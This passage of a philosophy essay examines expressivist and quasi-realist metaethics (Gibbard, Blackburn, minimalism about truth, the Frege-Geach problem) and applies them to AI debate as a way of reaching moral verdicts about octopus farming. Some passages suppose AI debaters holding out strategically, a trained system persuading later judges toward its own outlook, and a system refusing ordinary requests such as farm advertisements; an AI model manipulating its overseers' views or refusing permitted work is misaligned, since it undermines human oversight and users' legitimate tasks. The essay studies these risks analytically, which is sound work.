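Now suppose Ann tells Ben that octopus farming is wrong, and Ben thinks he may accept either answer. He can agree that she has made no mistake and that he has no reason to reject her claim, yet still think the farming is fine, so asserting things to him would be pointless. By making her assertion, Ann therefore takes it for granted that Ben thinks there is an answer he ought not to rule out. If Ben is rational, he can work this out. He can either protest, which makes the discussion pointless, or go along with it and so take it for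 granted too. The same reasoning applies to Ann when Ben speaks.

So far, Ann and Ben could each be answering to a different standard. But then a claim that was right for Ann to accept might be wrong for Ben, and he would have no reason to accept it from her. If they are to rely on each other's claims, they must presuppose a common standard. Let Accₛ be the set of answers that a speaker s leaves open, where an answer, n, is a norm just detailed enough to settle the questions under discussion. Then the speakers presuppose that

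∃n ∀s Ought(n ∈ Accₛ)

There is an answer that none of them ought to rule out. They also presuppose something that Pérez Carballo and Santorio consider obvious, which is that a discussion is meant to end in agreement on one answer or another:

Ought(∃n ∀s Accₛ = {n})

Putting the two together gives their conclusion, which they call Convergence:

∃n ∀s Ought(Accₛ = {n})

On the third formula, there is one particular answer on which all the speakers ought to agree. It differs from the second in the position of "ought". A coin flip could satisfy the second formula, since everyone would hold the same answer after the toss. But the flip gives no support to the third, because people who flip a coin don't think there was already an answer they ought to reach.

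### What the argument establishes

Pérez Carballo and Santorio claim only that speakers presuppose Convergence, and say explicitly that presupposing it doesn't make it true. The "ought" concerns what is rational for someone taking part in a conversation, so it no longer binds people who leave. Two villages could each discuss octopus farming and each presuppose a single right answer, but have different answers in mind. A realist would want one standard for both villages, which the argument doesn't provide. Pérez Carballo and Santorio acknowledge that they have nothing to say about people who have never spoken to each other.

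An error theorist might reply that if speakers presuppose a standard that doesn't exist, moral discussion rests on a mistake. Pérez Carballo and Santorio answer that the presupposition is about what speakers ought to accept, so an expressivist can treat it as a further normative commitment instead of a false description of the world. That seems right, but then persuading anyone who doubts the presupposition will take a normative argument. Their argument also relies heavily on the observation that people can't approve of a moral assertion while declining to accept it. This is one of the features that make moral claims look like statements of fact, and Pérez Carballo and Santorio leave it to other expressivists to explain.

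They consider a woman who is sure that eating meat is wrong but thinks that morality doesn't settle whether to be a vegetarian or a vegan. They say she can discuss meat, but the choice between the two diets isn't really under discussion for her, since she doesn't intend to settle it. A judge in AI debate can't leave a choice unsettled in this way. If Judge 1 thought either rule about octopus farming was acceptable, Judge 1 would still have to name a winner, and the record would look the same as if only one rule had seemed acceptable. A third verdict, that either rule is acceptable, would record the difference.

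### Objections to a shared stock of norms

Marques (2021), in *Illocutionary force and attitude mode in normative disputes*, argues that reasonable people discuss norms without presupposing Convergence. She imagines two opera critics who have argued for years about whether Tebaldi or Callas is better. They know each other's arguments and neither will change their mind, but it isn't irrational for them to continue. In another example, a Moroccan cook tells a friend that tagine requires coriander, which tastes like soap to the friend. The friend won't follow the recipe, but she now knows what to expect in Morocco, and the cook can prepare her a portion without the herb. They have coordinated without agreeing on one way to make tagine.

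These examples don't refute Convergence, because the friend can treat the recipe as a fact about how Moroccans cook, and each critic may still think the other ought to agree. But the tagine example shows that people can coordinate without sharing a norm. Judge 1 and Judge 2 might live together peacefully if shops labelled farmed octopus clearly, and a debate that one of them had to win could fail to reveal this option.

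Marques also argues that Pérez Carballo and Santorio haven't explained how people come to share a norm, as opposed to learning that someone else accepts it. She compares moral claims with slurs. Someone who hears a slur learns that the speaker despises a group, and can take this for granted in the rest of the conversation without coming to despise the group too. This is a serious difficulty for the coordination view, because taking a norm for granted during a conversation doesn't commit anyone to living by it. A judge could accept for the length of a debate that octopus farming is wrong, name the winner, and still eat octopus afterward.

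Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018) offer a related model, in which a moral disagreement is a clash between two proposals for changing the norms of a conversation. If neither speaker gives way, neither claim is true or false. Marques objects that bad actors could then get rid of a norm by refusing to accept it. In her imagined example, set in May 2020, President Trump calls for the economy to reopen soon, and the medical adviser Anthony Fauci replies that it is too soon. On Khoo and Knobe's model, Trump's refusal to agree would be enough to stop Fauci's claim from being true. AI debaters have a strong incentive to hold out in this way, so a debate can settle a norm only if the judge does it.

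### Whom a verdict could coordinate

The debaters are trying to settle only who wins. For Pérez Carballo and Santorio, a question is under discussion only if every speaker intends to settle it, which would seem to rule out the moral question in an AI debate. But Marques has a good counterexample. In 2017, the US attorney general Jeff Sessions repeatedly told a Senate hearing that he couldn't remember whether he had spoken to Russians at a Washington hotel. He didn't intend to settle the question, but it was plainly under discussion, and she suggests that the rules of the procedure put it there. The rules of AI debate could likewise put a moral question under discussion.

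The coordination view can also hold when the debaters want opposite results. Opposing lawyers do too, and a trial can still settle what a community will tolerate. But people accept a court's decision partly because they recognise its authority and can appeal against it. Someone would have to give the judge of an AI debate that kind of standing.

The influence is also one-sided. In the discussions that Gibbard describes, people who press a norm on others may have to make concessions themselves, and they usually have to live with the result. An AI debater doesn't have to do either. The judge's verdicts affect its training, but they may only teach it to argue differently. Pérez Carballo and Santorio's argument for a common standard depends on speakers relying on each other, but a judge who knows that a system would have argued the other side on request has little reason to rely on its moral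 claims. The judge can still use the debate to think the question through, and may presuppose that it has an answer. But in that case, their argument gives no reason to suppose that anyone else ought to reach the same answer.

A verdict might at least coordinate the judge with their later self. Someone wondering whether to stop eating octopus could use a debate to settle on a policy and keep to it. This is useful if the policy lasts, though the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months.

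Coordinating the judge with other people is harder. Suppose a company consults a hundred judges, and sixty respond like Judge 1 and forty like Judge 2. If the company follows the majority, it has a rule for its own AI system, but the judges disagree as much as before. If it saves money by picking one judge at random, it has a 40 per cent chance of adopting the opposite rule. Even if that judge thinks carefully and attends to everything that matters, a lottery has settled the question for everyone else, and Pérez Carballo and Santorio argued that people don't accept lotteries as a way to settle moral questions.

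The company could instead publish the debate, so that other people can see whether it convinces them, or have the judges discuss the case before they vote, as a jury does. Either change would bring the process closer to what Lenman has in mind, but would take far more human time than having one person read a short exchange.

If the company trains its system on the verdict, the system may follow the norm with every user. It might refuse to write advertisements for an octopus farm, or mention the animals' suffering when someone asks for a recipe. Many users would adapt to this without knowing that a debate had taken place. *The possibility of moral community* (Lenman 2024) concerns communities whose members aim to live by shared standards and expect each other to conform. Users who have only got used to how the system responds don't yet have that aim.

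### When verdicts train the systems that persuade judges

Some of those users will judge later debates. Lyu and colleagues found that conversations with a model moved people towards whichever moral outlook the experimenters had given it. If earlier verdicts determine a system's outlook, the system could move later judges towards that outlook, even if both sides get a fair hearing in every debate.

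Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 55 per cent of potential judges oppose octopus farming. The company trains its system on the majority's verdict, and before each new round of debates the system persuades a tenth of those who still disagree. Opposition rises to 59.5 per cent after one round and to about 84 per cent after ten. If opposition had started at 45 per cent, the same process would have reduced it to about 16 per cent. A ten-point difference, which might depend only on where the company recruited its judges, would grow to almost seventy points, even if nobody learned anything new about octopuses.

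The calculation assumes that the effects of persuasion last from one round to the next. The effect of a single conversation may not last, but people who use a system every day would hear its view repeatedly. They would also talk to friends and to other companies' systems, and those conversations might move their views in the opposite direction.

Training could narrow the debates as well. If the first judges rarely respond to the claim that people's enjoyment counts for more, debaters may stop making it, and a later judge who would have found it decisive may never hear it.

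Someone who wanted only coordination would have to regard the growing agreement as a success. The coin-flip objection explains why most people wouldn't, since an accident of recruitment could have decided which norm they came to share. Lenman would ask whether their attitude survives learning where it came from. He thinks his fondness for children survives learning that it evolved, but he would withdraw a moral judgement if he found that a hypnotist had planted it. People who learned how they came to oppose octopus farming might react either way. They might be glad if the system had drawn their attention to the animals' suffering, but they would have reason to think again if it had simply repeated its view until they stopped objecting.

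To find out how much of the agreement comes from the system, the company could randomly assign some people to use it and others not to, then show both groups the same debates. If their verdicts diverge over several rounds, the system is probably responsible. The group without the system isn't necessarily right, because the system may have given the other group good arguments. The company could then bring the two groups together to discuss octopus farming, since on Lenman's account a shared norm would have to survive scrutiny by both.

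## The quasi-realist view: the verdict can be true in the only sense there is

Suppose that everyone who uses the company's system comes to oppose octopus farming, and that their shared norm survives all the scrutiny Lenman would require. It still seems to make sense to ask whether they are right. Quasi-realists think this is a good question and that an expressivist can answer yes. They agree with Ayer that moral claims express attitudes, but he would have called the question empty because he thought moral claims are neither true nor false. Quasi-realists rely instead on a modest account of truth called minimalism.

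### What it takes for a statement to be true

Philosophers have often thought of truth as a relation between a statement and the world, such as correspondence to a fact, and have tried to work out what that relation is. Minimalists think there is nothing to work out. On the view that Paul Horwich defends in *Truth* (1998), anyone who accepts the instances of a simple schema understands the word "true":

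"p" is true if and only if p

An instance has the same sentence in both places, as in "'Octopuses have three hearts' is true if and only if octopuses have three hearts." To find out whether the sentence is true, we have to find out about octopuses, and minimalists think there is no further question about what its truth consists in.

The word "true" is still useful. Golub's *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism* describes it as a device for endorsing claims and generalising about them. If someone says "Everything the zoologist told the judge is true", they endorse all the zoologist's statements to the judge without repeating them, and perhaps without having heard them. Minimalists hold that people have the word because it lets them do this, and that they don't need it to explain why sentences mean what they mean.

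The schema also applies to moral sentences, so "Octopus farming is wrong" is true if and only if octopus farming is wrong. Judge 1, who thinks it is wrong, can therefore call the sentence true without committing to anything new. An expressivist can call the judgement true and still explain it as disapproval of octopus farming.

### How Gibbard and Blackburn came to speak of moral truth

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Gibbard denied that judgements about what to do and feel can be true or false. He had dropped this denial by *Thinking How to Live* (2003). The denial made sense only if judgements about octopuses could have some substantial kind of truth that judgements about wrongness could not. Once he took minimalism seriously, he no longer had a clear idea of what that kind of truth would be.

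If the schema applies to moral sentences, the old denial leads to a contradiction. Suppose an expressivist wants to stay out of the dispute between Judge 1 and Judge 2, and says that "Octopus farming is wrong" is neither true nor false. By the schema, if the sentence isn't true, octopus farming is not wrong. A sentence is false when its negation is true, so if this one isn't false, it is not the case that octopus farming is not wrong. Instead of staying neutral, the expressivist has contradicted themselves by rejecting both judges' verdicts.

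Blackburn uses minimalism extensively. *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* (Simpson 2017) reports that Blackburn accepts that there are moral truths, that moral judgements are beliefs which represent moral facts, and that some of those facts don't depend on anyone's mind. He reaches each of these claims by treating another word the way Horwich treats "true". *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism* (Akhlaghi 2023) sets out the schemas, which work as follows for Judge 1's verdict.

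| What an expressivist may say | When they may say it |
|---|---|
| "Octopus farming is wrong" is true | If and only if octopus farming is wrong |
| "Octopus farming is wrong" expresses a belief | If and only if the sentence is fit to be true or false |
| Octopus farming has the property of being wrong | If and only if "Octopus farming is wrong" is true |
| The sentence represents octopus farming as wrong | If and only if it has the truth condition that octopus farming is wrong |

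A minimalist can also speak of moral facts, since calling it a fact that octopus farming is wrong just repeats that it is wrong. Knowledge requires a little more than truth, because people can have true opinions by luck. Gibbard suggests, roughly, that calling someone's opinion knowledge is partly planning to rely on opinions formed the way theirs was. Someone who said that Judge 1 *knows* octopus farming is wrong would then be sharing the verdict and also endorsing the judge as a guide.

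None of this requires Blackburn or Gibbard to give up expressivism. They still explain moral judgements in terms of attitudes, or plans in Gibbard's later work, and only then add talk of truth and fact. Blackburn once remarked that realists and anti-realists differ in how they get to say things, not in what they end up saying.

### What someone means by calling the verdict correct

Suppose Judge 1 names the first debater the winner, and a designer announces that debate has found the correct answer about octopus farming. We can use the schema to translate her claim in three steps.

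1. The answer that won the debate is that octopus farming is wrong.
2. That answer is correct if and only if "Octopus farming is wrong" is true.
3. "Octopus farming is wrong" is true if and only if octopus farming is wrong.

So by calling the verdict correct, the designer has committed herself to the view that octopus farming is wrong, which for an expressivist means she has expressed opposition to it. She may have meant to comment on the method from outside, but she has taken Judge 1's side in the moral argument. If someone challenges her, she has to talk about octopuses and what people may do to them.

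The same applies to anyone who sets a standard for the debate in advance. Kovařík and Carey left open how someone would specify τ, their measure of an answer's distance from the truth, for a moral or political question. A quasi-realist can specify it for octopus farming by setting τ to 0 for the answer that it is wrong and 1 for the answer that it isn't. This definition is valid, but only someone who already opposes octopus farming would think it measures distance from the truth.

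A designer who has no view about octopuses can still say something. Judge 1 and Judge 2 gave contradictory verdicts, so she can say that they aren't both correct. She can also endorse verdicts without knowing what they are. If she says that all of debate's moral verdicts will be correct, she means that, for any p,

if the verdict is that p, then p

The word "correct" is useful here because she couldn't list the verdicts. But the claim is much bolder than it may sound, since it commits her to opposing whatever the judges go on to condemn and accepting whatever they go on to permit, on questions nobody has yet asked. A company that advertises a system as giving correct moral answers makes a similar commitment, and potential customers could reasonably ask what entitles it to do so.

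### Why accepting a verdict does not make it true

On the emotivist view, nothing could make the claim "It is wrong to make any animal suffer for a taste" correct. A quasi-realist can say that this claim is correct if and only if it is wrong to make any animal suffer for a taste. The whole verdict, including its moral part, can therefore be true in the same sense as the claim that octopuses suffer.

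The judge doesn't appear in this condition. For a quasi-realist, the claim that octopus farming would become acceptable if a debater could get Judge 1 to accept it is itself a moral claim, and an implausible one. People who object to the animals' suffering don't usually think it would matter less if a judge stopped caring about it. Blackburn likewise reads the claim that moral truths are independent of people's minds as a moral view about what makes actions wrong. So if the company's system gradually persuades most of its users to oppose octopus farming, that doesn't make the practice any more wrong.

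On Irving and Askell's definition, if Judge 1 and Judge 2 still disagreed after reflection, each could have their own right answer. A quasi-realist would say that one of them is mistaken, and Blackburn has an account of how people can suspect that they themselves are mistaken. But the quasi-realist has to take a side in the disagreement to say which judge is mistaken.

A realist might object that this is too easy. Judge 2 can use the same schema to say, as confidently as Judge 1, that it is true that octopus farming is acceptable and that Judge 1's verdict is false. The quasi-realist can reply that no theory of truth can settle what people may do to octopuses. That is fair, since realists also have to argue about suffering and enjoyment to show which judge is right. But it means that minimalism lets a designer state her confidence in a verdict without giving her any reason for that confidence.

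The three steps translate the claim that the answer is correct, but not the claim in the designer's announcement that it was "found", since someone could reach a correct answer by flipping a coin. For the factual premise, a designer can explain why debate might do better than a coin. If octopuses suffer, the suffering affects how they behave, and a debater can cite what researchers observe. If octopuses didn't suffer, the observations would be different, and an honest debater would have an easier time defending the opposite answer. The schema provides no such explanation for the moral premise.

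### Can a moral sentence be true or false at all?

The translation also assumes that moral sentences are truth-apt, meaning that they can be true or false, and some philosophers reject this. The schema applies only to truth-apt sentences, so putting "Boo to octopus farms!" into it produces nonsense. If "Octopus farming is wrong" works like booing, as the early expressivists thought, the quasi-realist should not have put it into the schema either.

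"Octopus farming is wrong" is a declarative sentence, it can follow "I believe that" or "if", and people have standards for when to assert it and when to withdraw it. On one minimalist account, which Golub calls disciplined syntacticism, a sentence needs nothing more to be truth-apt. Ayer would then be wrong on grammatical grounds alone. He himself held that calling a statement true adds nothing to it, and critics have argued that he could not then consistently deny that moral statements are true or false.

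Jackson, Oppy and Smith (1994), in *Minimalism and truth aptness*, object that truth-aptness is not minimal, whether or not truth is. A truth-apt sentence is one that people can use to say what they believe. To count as a belief, a state must, among other things, respond to evidence and combine with desires to guide action. Whether moral judgements do these things is a question about psychology, which nobody can answer by looking at the grammar of moral sentences.

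The problem also arises outside ethics. As Jackson and colleagues point out, some philosophers hold that conditionals such as "If the farm opened, the neighbours complained" are more or less acceptable but neither true nor false. These philosophers may be wrong, but they know that conditionals are grammatical sentences and that people have standards for using them, so it would be surprising if those facts were enough to refute them.

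A minimalist can agree with Jackson and colleagues that a sentence is truth-apt only if it expresses a belief, and then infer from a moral sentence's truth-aptness that whatever it expresses is a belief, as in the second row of the table above. The two sides disagree about whether "belief", like "true", should be understood in a minimal sense, so this reply works only for someone already willing to extend minimalism to belief.

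Another reply is to concede that grammar alone does not make a sentence truth-apt. Golub notes that even minimalists mostly accept this, since a sentence full of nonsense words can be perfectly grammatical. He thinks a minimalist can state the further conditions without relying on a more demanding notion of truth or belief, though he admits that this is contentious. Quasi-realists have also looked beyond grammar. Blackburn tries to explain why creatures with attitudes would want to express them in declarative sentences, for instance to draw out the consequences of an attitude and notice when two attitudes conflict. If he succeeds, moral sentences are truth-apt because of the way people reason with them.

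Jackson and colleagues seem right that the quick argument fails, but this doesn't show that moral sentences are not truth-apt. Judge 1's opposition to octopus farming would probably weaken if zoologists showed that the animals feel nothing, so in that respect it responds to evidence as a belief does. The principle that it is wrong to make any animal suffer for a taste is harder to classify, because it isn't clear what evidence would count against it. The octopus debate depends on that principle, and if the principle is not truth-apt, the emotivists were right about that part of the verdict.

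### When every word becomes minimal

A quasi-realist who extends minimalism to belief faces a different difficulty, because they can no longer distinguish themselves from realists as expressivists used to, by denying that moral judgements are beliefs. In *Minimalism, Fiction and Ethical Truth*, Oppy distinguishes local minimalism, which covers a limited range of expressions, from global minimalism, which covers them all. Quasi-realists have moved a long way towards global minimalism.

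James Dreier named the difficulty in "Meta-Ethics and the Problem of Creeping Minimalism" (2004). "Minimalism sucks the substance out of heavy-duty metaphysical concepts", he wrote, and this helps expressivists talk about ethics the way other people do. But whenever a realist proposes a claim as one that only realists can make, a quasi-realist can find an undemanding reading of it and agree. Simpson gives an example. The realist Richard Boyd had defined moral realism by three claims, roughly that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of what people think, and that ordinary moral reasoning is often a reliable way to gain moral knowledge. In 2015, Blackburn wrote that he agreed with all three.

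A realist and a quasi-realist watching the octopus debate might therefore make identical comments. Both could say that Judge 1 believes a moral truth and that Judge 2 has missed a moral fact. Some philosophers think this shows that expressivism has lost its distinctive content, whereas Blackburn has sometimes suggested that realism is the view with nothing distinctive to add.

Akhlaghi argues that no way of drawing the line between expressivism and realism will satisfy both sides, at least when one side accepts minimalism and the other rejects it. One proposal is to use "true" for what minimalists mean and "TRUE" for something more demanding, such as correspondence to reality. Expressivists would then claim that the verdict is true, and realists that it is TRUE. Akhlaghi objects that minimalists can't accept this account of the dispute, because they think there is only one kind of truth,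 and many of them find the supposed second kind unintelligible.

Simpson is more optimistic. He thinks a minimalist can understand a more demanding notion if someone defines it. If a realist says that the word "wrong" tracks wrongness, meaning that wrongness causes people to use it, a minimalist understands the claim and can deny it. This seems a good answer, but it helps only with realists who offer a definition. Some would say that moral truth is correspondence to the moral facts and decline to explain correspondence further, and a minimalist may still not know what they are adding.

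### What explains a moral judgement

Dreier proposed a solution that doesn't need a second kind of truth. He asked what it consists in for someone to make a moral judgement. Applied to Judge 1, the question is how to complete this sentence:

Judge 1's thinking that octopus farming is wrong consists in nothing more than ___

An expressivist can fill the gap with an attitude, such as being against octopus farming or planning to have no part in it. Dreier thought a realist would have to mention wrongness, because on a realist view, thinking that something is wrong means standing in some relation to that property. The expressivist may agree that the property exists, on a minimalist understanding of "property", but it doesn't help explain what Judge 1 is thinking.

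Matthew Chrisman objected in 2008 that this can't be how realists explain false judgements. Suppose octopus farming is acceptable but Judge 1 thinks it is wrong. Then there is no fact of its being wrong for Judge 1 to be related to. A realist can answer that Judge 1 is related to the *property* of wrongness and mistakenly applies it to octopus farming. Simpson thinks this answer saves Dreier from the objection but assumes too much about how realists and their allies must explain thought. The nineteenth-century astronomer Le Verrier wrongly believed that a planet, Vulcan, existed near the Sun. His beliefs represented the world as containing Vulcan, even though there was no such planet for them to be related to. Error theorists might say something similar about wrongness.

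Simpson therefore shifts the line. He contrasts expressivists with everyone who explains moral thought by what it represents, which includes error theorists as well as realists. By minimalist standards, expressivists have to admit that the word "wrong" represents actions as wrong. They can still deny that this is why it means what it does. The two sides give their explanations in different orders, with each arrow running from what explains to what it explains:

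- **Expressivist:** sentences using "wrong" express certain attitudes → "wrong" means *wrong* → "wrong" represents actions as wrong
- **A realist who relies on tracking:** "wrong" tracks wrongness → "wrong" represents actions as wrong → "wrong" means *wrong*

Tracking is on the second line because Simpson doesn't want a realist to count as an expressivist merely by avoiding the word "representation". A philosopher who explains moral thought by something that could plausibly be what representation is, such as a causal connection with wrongness, doesn't count as an expressivist.

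Golub doubts that this contrast holds if minimalism is correct. He asks what "representation" means in the claim that realists use it to explain moral thought. It might mean a general relation between language and the world that could hold for any subject. But thoroughgoing minimalists think that no such relation explains the meaning of any sentence, even one about tables and chairs. By this test, a minimalist couldn't be a realist about chairs, although Blackburn and Gibbard want to be realists about chairs but not about ethics.

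Alternatively, "representation" might mean causal tracking. Minimalists can accept that chairs cause people to talk about chairs, and that this helps to explain what "chair" means. But many moral realists would fail this second test. Non-naturalists such as David Enoch hold that moral properties are real but cause nothing, so they can't say that wrongness causes people to call things wrong. Causal tracking is therefore not much use for defining moral realism, because it would exclude some of the view's most committed defenders.

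Golub also considers a two-part explanation that Enoch offers for non-naturalists. First, Enoch proposes that the hypothesis that "wrong" refers to wrongness makes the best sense of the rules people follow in using the word, such as the rule that someone who thinks an action wrong should intend to avoid it. Second, he proposes that evolution pushed people towards valuing things, such as reciprocity, that happen to be valuable. Golub replies that the first part relies on a substantial relation of reference, which minimalists reject in every area. He concludes that a minimalist expressivist can be a moral realist, not just a quasi-realist, and he welcomes this because he thinks both views have important virtues. He acknowledges that others will take the same argument as a reason to reject minimalism.

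Golub's argument is strong against anyone who wants a single test for realism that minimalists can accept, but it doesn't show that Enoch and Blackburn agree about moral judgement. Enoch thinks that an explanation of what people mean by "wrong" has to mention a property that would exist whatever anyone felt, and Blackburn thinks it doesn't. If minimalism is correct, Enoch has made a mistake about reference that Blackburn avoids. Dreier's *The real and the quasi-real* (2018) sensibly suggests drawing the line between realism and quasi-realism differently for different purposes.

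### Why the judge reached the verdict

A designer has to decide how far to rely on debate, so she will want to know what led Judge 1 to the verdict that octopus farming is wrong. Dreier was asking what it is to think that octopus farming is wrong. These are different questions, but someone's answer to his affects what they can say in answer to hers.

An expressivist can fully explain both judges' verdicts without mentioning wrongness. Both judges heard that octopuses suffer. Judge 1 was already against making animals suffer for the sake of taste, or came to be against it while listening, whereas Judge 2 cared more about what people enjoy eating. A quasi-realist may add that Judge 1 was right and Judge 2 wrong, but this evaluates the verdicts and doesn't help explain how they came about. Blackburn considers it an advantage of his view that he doesn't have to suppose people somehow respond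 to a separate realm of values.

A realist who thinks that wrongness has effects will want to include wrongness in the explanation of the verdict. Suppose that being wrong just is causing needless suffering. The octopuses' suffering led to the research that the first debater cited, and the citation persuaded Judge 1, so wrongness helped to produce the verdict. Simpson reports an argument by Christine Tiefensee that expressivists could agree even with this. They would treat the claim that wrongness consists in causing needless suffering as a moral view that they happen to share. The order of explanation would still differ, because expressivists don't think the connection with suffering gives the word "wrong" its meaning. The realist also still has to explain why Judge 2, who heard about the same suffering, gave the opposite verdict.

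Enoch and other non-naturalists can't say that wrongness influenced either judge. They would explain the verdicts by the same speeches and dispositions as the expressivist would. They would also need a reason to expect that what Judge 1 cares about matches what matters. Enoch's appeal to evolution might provide one for long-standing human dispositions, but not for a disposition that an AI debater had produced in the judge ten minutes earlier.

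## Whether a moral claim can be refuted, or lied about, if it expresses an attitude

Debaters have to work with what the judge already accepts, and one of their main tools is pointing out contradictions. If a judge agrees that farmed octopuses suffer and that it is wrong to make any animal suffer for the sake of taste, the first debater can point out that the judge can't consistently call octopus farming acceptable. Irving and colleagues hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute, and this depends on debaters being able to show such contradictions. Since the 1960s, critics have argued that if moral claims express attitudes, they can't contradict one another in the way this requires.

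### The little-brother argument

The philosopher Peter Geach pressed the objection with a simple argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid, meaning that nobody can accept both premises and deny the conclusion without contradiction. On Ayer's view, someone who asserts the first premise voices disapproval of lying. Someone who asserts the second need not disapprove of lying, because people who see nothing wrong with it can accept the "if" sentence too. So if "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it voices, the words seem to mean different things in the two premises. The argument would then rely on a double meaning, like concluding that Barclays is beside a river because it is a bank, to adapt an example from *The Frege-Geach Problem*.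 The problem's name also credits Gottlob Frege, who noticed that a sentence can keep its meaning when nobody is asserting it.

A quasi-realist might reply that moral sentences are true or false in the minimal sense, and that valid arguments lead from truths to truths. But this reply assumes that moral sentences have a meaning even when nobody is asserting them, which is what the expressivist has to explain. On the minimalist schema, "octopus farming is wrong" is true if and only if octopus farming is wrong, and someone who accepts this doesn't thereby assert that octopus farming is wrong.

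R. M. Hare suggested a better reply in 1970. In *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, Schroeder (2008) credits it with setting the agenda for later expressivists. "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same thing in both. Expressivists can likewise let a complex sentence express a different attitude from its parts, as long as they explain how the parts determine that attitude.

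In 1984, Blackburn tried to explain in terms of attitudes why an argument like this is valid: lying is wrong; if lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong; so getting your brother to lie is wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took the second premise to express something like a commitment to disapproving of getting your brother to lie if you disapprove of lying. He said that someone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion has a "fractured sensibility". That seems to be a fault, but not obviously a contradiction. People often fail to have the attitudes they are committed to having, and a debater who pointed out such a failure in the judge would not have shown that the judge's views couldn't all be right.

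### Gibbard's worlds and norms

Gibbard's solution, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, builds on a common way of modelling belief, in which believing that farmed octopuses suffer means ruling out every possible world where they don't. Gibbard adds complete norms, each of which sorts every possible action into one of three classes: forbidden, required or optional. As Pérez Carballo and Santorio explain, the meaning of a sentence is then a set of pairs, each made up of a world w and a norm n. For the octopus debate, the sets are:

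"Farmed octopuses suffer" = {⟨w, n⟩: farmed octopuses suffer in w}

"Octopus farming is wrong" = {⟨w, n⟩: n forbids octopus farming as it is in w}

Suppose there are only two worlds, one where farmed octopuses suffer and one where they don't, and only three norms. The first norm forbids making any animal suffer for the sake of taste, the second forbids this only for vertebrates, and the third doesn't forbid it at all. Octopuses have no backbone, so only the first norm covers them. None of the norms forbids octopus farming for any other reason. Combining each world with each norm gives six pairs.

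| World | Animals the norm protects | "Farmed octopuses suffer" | "It is wrong to make any animal suffer for a taste" | "Octopus farming is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They suffer | All | yes | yes | yes |
| They suffer | Vertebrates | yes | no | no |
| They suffer | None | yes | no | no |
| They don't suffer | All | no | yes | no |
| They don't suffer | Vertebrates | no | no | no |
| They don't suffer | None | no | no | no |

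The factual premise leaves the top three pairs. Adding the moral premise leaves only the top pair, where the conclusion also holds. Anyone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion has therefore ruled out every pair, which is what Gibbard means by inconsistency.

The little-brother argument works the same way. Its second premise rules out norms that forbid lying but allow getting your brother to lie. Someone can accept this premise without disapproving of lying, because it doesn't rule out norms that allow both. The first premise rules out every norm that allows lying, so all the remaining norms forbid getting your brother to lie.

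The table also shows the limits of refutation. Judge 2, who accepts that octopuses suffer, belongs in the third row, which contains no contradiction. The comparison with dogs may rule that row out, but Judge 2 can then move to the second row, where the norm protects only vertebrates. The debater then has to argue that having a backbone doesn't matter, which requires another moral claim that Judge 2 accepts.

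### What the table doesn't explain

Gibbard's model classifies these arguments correctly, but critics say it doesn't explain why the attitudes are inconsistent. Beliefs are inconsistent when they can't all be true. Octopuses can't both suffer and not suffer, so someone who believes both must be wrong about something. But Gibbard defined his norms so that they can't both forbid and allow the same action.

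Someone could draw a similar table for tastes, with complete lists that put every food under either "liked" or "disliked". By that table, a person with mixed feelings about octopus would be contradicting themselves, but mixed feelings aren't a mistake. Accepting a norm must differ from having a taste in some way that makes conflict a mistake, and the table can't show how. *The Frege-Geach Problem* warns against treating a test for a successful solution as the solution itself. Pérez Carballo and Santorio consider Gibbard's approach the most promising, but they acknowledge and set aside the worry that he can't say what makes two norms inconsistent without stipulating it or arguing in a circle.

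Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, traced the problem to the word "not". It is easy to confuse accepting that something is not wrong with merely not accepting that it is wrong. A "not" can go in three places in "The judge thinks that farming octopuses is wrong", but in only two in "The judge disapproves of farming octopuses".

| What the judge thinks | The same state as disapproval |
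|---|---|
| The judge thinks that farming octopuses is wrong | The judge disapproves of farming octopuses |
| The judge does not think that farming octopuses is wrong | The judge does not disapprove of farming octopuses |
| The judge thinks that farming octopuses is not wrong | ? |
| The judge thinks that not farming octopuses is wrong | The judge disapproves of not farming octopuses |

The empty cell matters for AI debate because it is the position that the second debater defends. An undecided judge doesn't disapprove of octopus farming, but hasn't accepted that it is all right. If the judge has to answer yes or no, a "no" could mean that the judge is undecided or that the judge is sure the farms do nothing wrong.

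Schroeder shows that "Farming octopuses is not wrong" can't express any form of disapproval. Two beliefs clash when their contents are incompatible, and so do two intentions. It is a mistake to believe both that it will rain and that it won't, or to intend both to leave and to stay. (Wondering is different, since a person can wonder both whether it will rain and whether it won't without making a mistake.) Suppose that disapproval behaves like belief, and that "Farming octopuses is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act x. To clash with disapproval of farming octopuses, x must be incompatible with farming them. Likewise, "Not farming octopuses is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act y that is incompatible with not farming them. A person must either farm octopuses or not, so nobody can do both x and y. Someone who thinks that octopus farming is optional accepts both sentences,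 so they would disapprove of two incompatible acts and thereby contradict themselves, which is absurd.

Expressivists have therefore added a separate attitude, often called tolerance. But they have to explain why it is a mistake to both disapprove of something and tolerate it. Schroeder compares them with someone who says that being permissible and being impermissible are two unrelated properties, and just assumes that nothing can have both. "And" and "or" create similar gaps, so an expressivist may need a new attitude for every new kind of complex sentence. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept this. Schroeder replies that they have listed what expressivists need to explain without explaining it. Horgan and Timmons have also proposed attaching the "not" to the word "wrong" instead of to the whole sentence, but Mabrito (2018), in *Does Contrary-Forming Predicate Negation Solve the Negation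 Problem?*, argues that this is incomplete too.

### What the replies cost

In *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard replaced norms with plans and imagined planners who have decided what to do in every possible situation. Schroeder objects that these planners are never neutral. If they don't plan to avoid octopus farming, they plan to do it, so thinking that octopus farming isn't wrong becomes the same as thinking that it's wrong not to farm octopuses. In 2006, Dreier repaired this by letting planners be indifferent, which differs from being undecided because an indifferent planner has decided that either choice will do. But Dreier still has to assume that a planner who is indifferent about octopus farming disagrees with one who rejects it, and Schroeder thinks that disagreement is what needs explaining.

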